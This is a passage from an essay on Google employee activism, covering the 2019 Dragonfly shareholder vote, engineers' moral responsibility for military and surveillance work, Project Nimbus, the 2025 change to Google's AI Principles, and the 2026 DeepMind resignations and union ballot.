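Holsclaw was also due to read from a statement by an anonymous colleague who had grown up in China. Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019) prints the statement in full. The colleague was a second child under the one-child policy, "born as evidence of a crime", and the government had forced their mother to abort a third. They had stayed silent while others at Google debated whether to do business with that government, and could not understand why the question was open to debate. Their mother used to say that the officials who had made the family's life impossible were not cruel tyrants themselves but obeyed leaders they could not influence. The colleague was afraid of becoming like those officials. They asked the board to examine Dragonfly the way Google's engineers examine a technical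 failure, by working out what had gone wrong and writing guidance for the next time.

The board replied that no work on the project was under way and that Google would carry out "proper human rights due diligence" before launching any new search product. Part of the reply repeated, almost word for word, Sengupta's confidential message to the Dragonfly team in December. The sponsors wanted an assessment during development, and Dragonfly's history supported their case. Google had worked on the app for more than 18 months before the public knew of it, and just before a launch the company would already have made its main decisions about phone numbers and data centres. However, shareholders who believed the board's reply had little reason to order a study of a product that Google had stopped developing. At the meeting, Kent Walker repeated that Google had no plans for a search engine in China.

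Knapp again spoke for Zevin and repeated the previous year's request for a report on executive pay. NECN reported that Knapp told the meeting that almost all the colleagues they looked up to had left Google since then, and that many had written in their resignation letters that the company had betrayed its stated values. The board's new response was that its pay committee already considered such goals when it assessed individual executives.

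Accounts of the meeting differ on the number of shareholder proposals. CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company* counts 13, while Abril's *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting* (2019) counts 14. Alphabet's official filing of the results explains the difference. Its proxy statement listed 13 proposals, and a shareholder presented one more at the meeting, on compliance with sanctions. It received 139 votes.

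All 14 proposals failed. Page and Brin held 51.3 per cent of the votes through their supervoting shares, so a proposal they both opposed could get at most 48.7 per cent. Alphabet also counted a signed proxy form with no instructions as a vote against each of the printed proposals. Support still varied widely between proposals in the official figures. The last column of the table assumes that the founders still had the roughly 392 million votes they held in 2018 and cast them all against each proposal.

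| Proposal, June 2019 | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights for all shares | 198.0 | 460.8 | 30% | 74% |
| Recovery of pay from executives after misconduct | 162.6 | 495.1 | 25% | 61% |
| Report on managing the risk of sexual harassment | 115.2 | 533.7 | 18% | 45% |
| Report on sustainability and diversity metrics (presented by Knapp) | 63.8 | 592.8 | 10% | 24% |
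| Human rights impact assessment of search in China (presented by Holsclaw) | 14.2 | 638.9 | 2% | 5% |
| Employee representative on the board | 11.6 | 647.2 | 2% | 4% |

Knapp's proposal did slightly better than in 2018. The Dragonfly proposal did far worse and would have failed by a wide margin under any voting system. Outside investors were willing to vote against the board on voting rights and executive misconduct, but very few supported the employees on China or on a board seat for staff. Employees spoke at the meeting, but neither founder attended.

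Knapp then joined a rally outside, organised by Silicon Valley Rising, a group of unions and activists, and told the crowd that Google should have included employees in its discussions from the start so that they did not have to protest. Knapp told Roll Call that employees from marginalised backgrounds could have warned the company about many of its "major disasters", and that many had tried (*Google workers, labor advocates confront parent Alphabet over practices*, 2019). Knapp did not name the disasters. On Dragonfly, at least, Zunger's team had warned executives about the danger to users more than a year before the leak.

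In July 2019, a month after the meeting, Fortune's *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (2019) reported the end of the project. "Terminated" was firmer than "no plans", but it applied only to Dragonfly. In March, one source familiar with the project had told The Intercept that they were still waiting for Google to declare censorship itself unacceptable.

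## Engineers' responsibility for military and surveillance technology

Knapp objected to Project Maven because of surveillance and to Dragonfly because of censorship. Both objections rest on a general view of what engineers are responsible for and what employers owe them. Knapp never set out this view in one place, so one has to piece it together from remarks in the June 2019 interview and quotations from a farewell post.

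### An argument from short remarks

Knapp told Decrypted that they had joined the technology industry, and Google, to make positive change, and that they could have gone to a defence contractor if they had wanted that kind of work. On this view, engineers who choose an employer for what it makes are making a moral choice. If the company secretly starts making something else, they end up serving a purpose they never chose. Engineers therefore need to know what their work is for before they can take responsibility for it. Knapp learned about Dragonfly from the press and was "frankly shocked".

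Engineers also need to talk to one another. Speaking about women who had experienced harassment, Knapp said the biggest change at Google was that employees now understood "that we need to talk to each other". Otherwise each would stay in a separate compartment and think, "Maybe I'm the crazy one." Applying the remark to military work is an inference, but it fits Dragonfly well because managers had warned engineers on that project not to discuss it with colleagues.

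The argument supports disclosure and the freedom to refuse or resign, but it does not establish that military work is wrong. Someone who joined Google hoping to help the armed forces could make the same complaint if the company secretly dropped that work. The conclusion that Google should have cancelled the projects also depends on Knapp's separate objections to surveillance and censorship.

Its starting point is also open to doubt. Google sells many products to many customers, and nobody promised new staff that it would not add others. A company also cannot brief 88,000 people on every product, especially classified ones. But it could usually tell them who the customer is and roughly what the product does, which would address much of Knapp's concern.

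### The farewell post and retaliation

Later in 2019, Knapp announced on Medium that they were leaving Google. According to Business Insider, they wrote that they had once thought the company's support for employee-led action was "heartfelt rather than public-relations posturing", but had changed their mind partly because of secret projects such as Dragonfly. "When Google apologizes for things, they're sorry they got caught," Knapp wrote, and urged colleagues not to let the company get away with it. Google changed course on both Maven and Dragonfly only after leaks, which is consistent with Knapp's view, but also with executives having honestly misjudged how their staff would react.

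Knapp also wrote that they "believe retaliation occurred", but gave no details. In the interview a few months earlier, they had given one example of this kind of pressure. Human resources staff would advise an employee to step back from the internal mailing lists. If the employee asked whether this was an order, the staff would say it was only a suggestion, then try to get a written record saying it had been an order. Knapp thought other companies did the same. Knapp also said Google had told Meredith Whittaker, the walkout organiser, that she could no longer concentrate on her research at AI Now.

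Google said that its policies prohibit retaliation, that employees can report it and that the company investigates every report. It did not immediately respond to Business Insider about Knapp's departure. Without details, an outsider cannot tell whether Google punished Knapp for organising. Employees' fear of punishment is easier to document. In May 2019 they held a sit-in to share stories of retaliation, and far fewer took part than in the walkout of 20,000 people six months earlier. *Decrypted* suggested that some may have stayed away because they were nervous.

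Knapp ended more hopefully, saying that they had passed on what they knew and that more people were working for change than when Knapp started. "This is a relay race," they wrote. "Not all of us will see the finish, but we will win together." If one engineer is easy to isolate or wear out, a campaign has to be able to continue without any one of its members.

### Objections to the argument

Unlike elected governments, engineers at a private company do not answer to voters for defence policy. If their protest denies the armed forces a tool that the legislature has paid for, a small group has in effect overruled the public. The best reply is that a government's right to buy does not oblige anyone to sell. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, so the engineers withdrew their labour but did not block the policy. Google had also kept its part in Maven secret, so voters could not judge it.

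This reply justifies an engineer's refusal to help, but Knapp also said that no government should have the power to watch a whole city. That is a claim about the proper limits of the state, and Knapp would have to win support for it through politics like anyone else. The freedom to refuse has also become less secure. Hendrix recounts that early in 2026 the United States government labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company set limits on the use of its models, and that Anthropic effectively lost its federal contracts.

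Sundar Pichai objected to staff making such decisions. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference in November 2018. The 4,600 signatories of the Maven letter were only about 5 per cent of Google's employees, who might well have voted to keep the contract in a real referendum. But Knapp argues for information and a right to refuse, neither of which requires a vote. Pichai himself said that employees should be able to choose what they work on.

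The right to switch projects does little for people who build the systems that every project shares. A Google infrastructure engineer identified only as Alex told Hendrix that their work indirectly powers all the company's products, including those the Pentagon uses. Alex concluded that all Google employees are "equally responsible", but a person who trains software to find people in drone footage contributes more, and usually knows more, than one who keeps the servers running. Alex's situation still shows why employees need disclosure as well as a right to switch projects.

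Others argue that refusing is pointless because another supplier will do the work. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all worked on Maven after Google withdrew, and Knapp suspected that Google's own cloud was still involved. Google's refusal therefore spared nobody from surveillance, though it may have delayed the Pentagon. The reply is that people are responsible for their own actions, even if someone else would have done the same work. Otherwise nobody could blame anyone for taking a job that others would have taken. This settles the question of the engineer's own responsibility, but it does not protect the people the drones watch. Protecting them would take refusals across the industry, and Knapp was encouraged that the movement was "not even just Google anymore".

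Critics in Washington accused Google of turning down Pentagon work while building technology for the Chinese government. President Trump tweeted in March 2019 that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the US". A censored search app is not military aid, but the contrast was awkward for Google's executives, though not for Knapp, who opposed both projects. A harder objection to answer is that American engineers can protest publicly while Chinese engineers mostly cannot, so protest slows only democracies. Knapp does not answer this objection in any recorded statement. One could reply that a democracy gives up part of what it is defending if it copies China's surveillance, but that reply would not apply to a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

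### Project Nimbus and the firings of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms prevented either company from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google had calmed the Maven protest by letting an 18-month contract expire, but the Nimbus terms left it much less free to make a similar concession.

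Breese reports that Google has said the Nimbus contract is not meant for secret or highly sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence agencies. Training materials that leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Both can be true, because a ministry can use general-purpose tools in ways the contract was not meant for. This makes Nimbus harder to judge than Maven, where people knew what the software was supposed to find.

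Botros (2022) reported in *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits* that Ariel Koren, an employee who had opposed the contract, left in 2022, alleging retaliation and a climate of silencing. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins and protests at Google offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 workers and then about 20 more, saying they had disrupted its offices. The fired workers called it retaliation. For the 2018 walkout, by contrast, Pichai had made sure managers could arrange cover for participants. The company had become less tolerant, but the employees had also moved from leaving their desks for part of a day to occupying offices.

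### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

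Their case resembles the harder version of the China charge. It gives a reason to work with democratic governments in general, but it does not explain why Google had to drop every specific exclusion, since a company can help an ally and still decline some jobs. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who later resigned, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google could work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

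Google removed the pledge openly, so Knapp's complaint about secrecy does not apply, but their argument about choosing an employer still does. Engineers can rely on a published rule when they decide whether to take a job, but it gives them little protection once they are there if the company can delete it at will.

### A count of worker actions

The firings and the lost pledge suggest that employees had lost power since 2018. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), a paper for a conference on AI ethics, tried to measure such changes at Google and Microsoft. A March 2025 search of an American newspaper archive returned 11,859 articles. Two people sorted them by title, read the 1,201 that looked relevant and kept 154, from which they extracted 153 worker actions. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 per cent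 of the actions, and lawsuits 16 per cent. Pay and other working conditions were the most common cause, at 28 per cent. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 14 per cent.

Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla argues that they have also become less successful, partly because companies retaliate more and write contracts that workers' pressure cannot end. Nimbus fits that description. But the count includes only actions that newspapers reported, and editors may have lost interest. It also doesn't measure how often workers won, so the claim about success rests on individual cases.

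Abdalla then asked current and recent employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. From sets of four, they picked the most and least effective, then the most and least risky. An action's effectiveness score was the share of times they picked it as most effective minus the share they picked it as least effective. Riskier actions generally scored higher for impact (correlation 0.58), and strikes and disruptive protests rated high on both. Participants rated resigning in protest as much more effective than leaving quietly and only a little riskier, and they ranked lawsuits near the bottom for impact. They rated building a community among colleagues, which Knapp called their own greatest achievement at Google, among the most effective actions in the long run but only average when a cause was urgent.

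Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, so the rankings record the opinions of a few committed activists. Abdalla uses them to argue that the movement needs a "radical flank", a more confrontational wing that would make moderates look reasonable. The rankings cannot show that this would work, and Abdalla acknowledges that research on radical flanks is mixed.

### The protests of 2026

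The study's data ended before a new wave of protest. Early in 2026 about 1,500 Google workers signed a petition about the company's contracts with American immigration authorities. Among other things, they asked management to hold a question session on its government contracts and to declare limits on the use of its products for state violence. Alex told Hendrix that employees had learned everything they knew about the immigration work from the news. Knapp had made the same complaint about Dragonfly seven years earlier. By March management had not answered the petition.

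In late April Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Breese. More than 600 employees had written to Pichai to oppose it. That was about an eighth as many as signed the Maven letter, though employees had months to sign that one. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. With eight suppliers signed up, a refusal by Google alone would have changed even less than its refusal did in 2018.

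Several people resigned. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026) reports that Turner said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. He had spent months urging stronger restrictions and had drawn up a framework that, by his account, nobody evaluated. In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

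Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, was among those who left that month. She took sick leave and holiday from the day after the Pentagon contract became public, then resigned on 20 October. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

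Liguori's case complicates Knapp's argument because disclosure helps only if employees look for the information and can discuss it. Liguori told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined in 2023, although the contract had been public for two years. When she tried to discuss Nimbus, a senior manager refused to put it on a meeting's agenda, and Liguori said the company deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide". Her contract also banned her for life from disparaging the company. After she spoke out, a Google executive told British staff in early November that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company.

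Alex had the same worries but stayed, reasoning that if everyone who objected left, only indifferent people would remain. Abdalla quotes a former Google engineer, Hasan Ibraheem, who accepts this argument only for a time: "Organizing does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely." Turner's months of lobbying suggest that an insider can reach senior people and still fail.

Some DeepMind employees in London are now seeking a formal role in such decisions. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it respected its employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that a vote was coming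 and that the union would represent 1,200 people.

The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology for automated killing or surveillance. This would turn much of what Knapp asked for into an enforceable agreement. The employees have some power to obtain it because Google would struggle to replace them. Management argues that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law gives that argument some support, since statutory recognition generally obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Even if the union wins its ballot, it may still need Google's consent to negotiate over military work.
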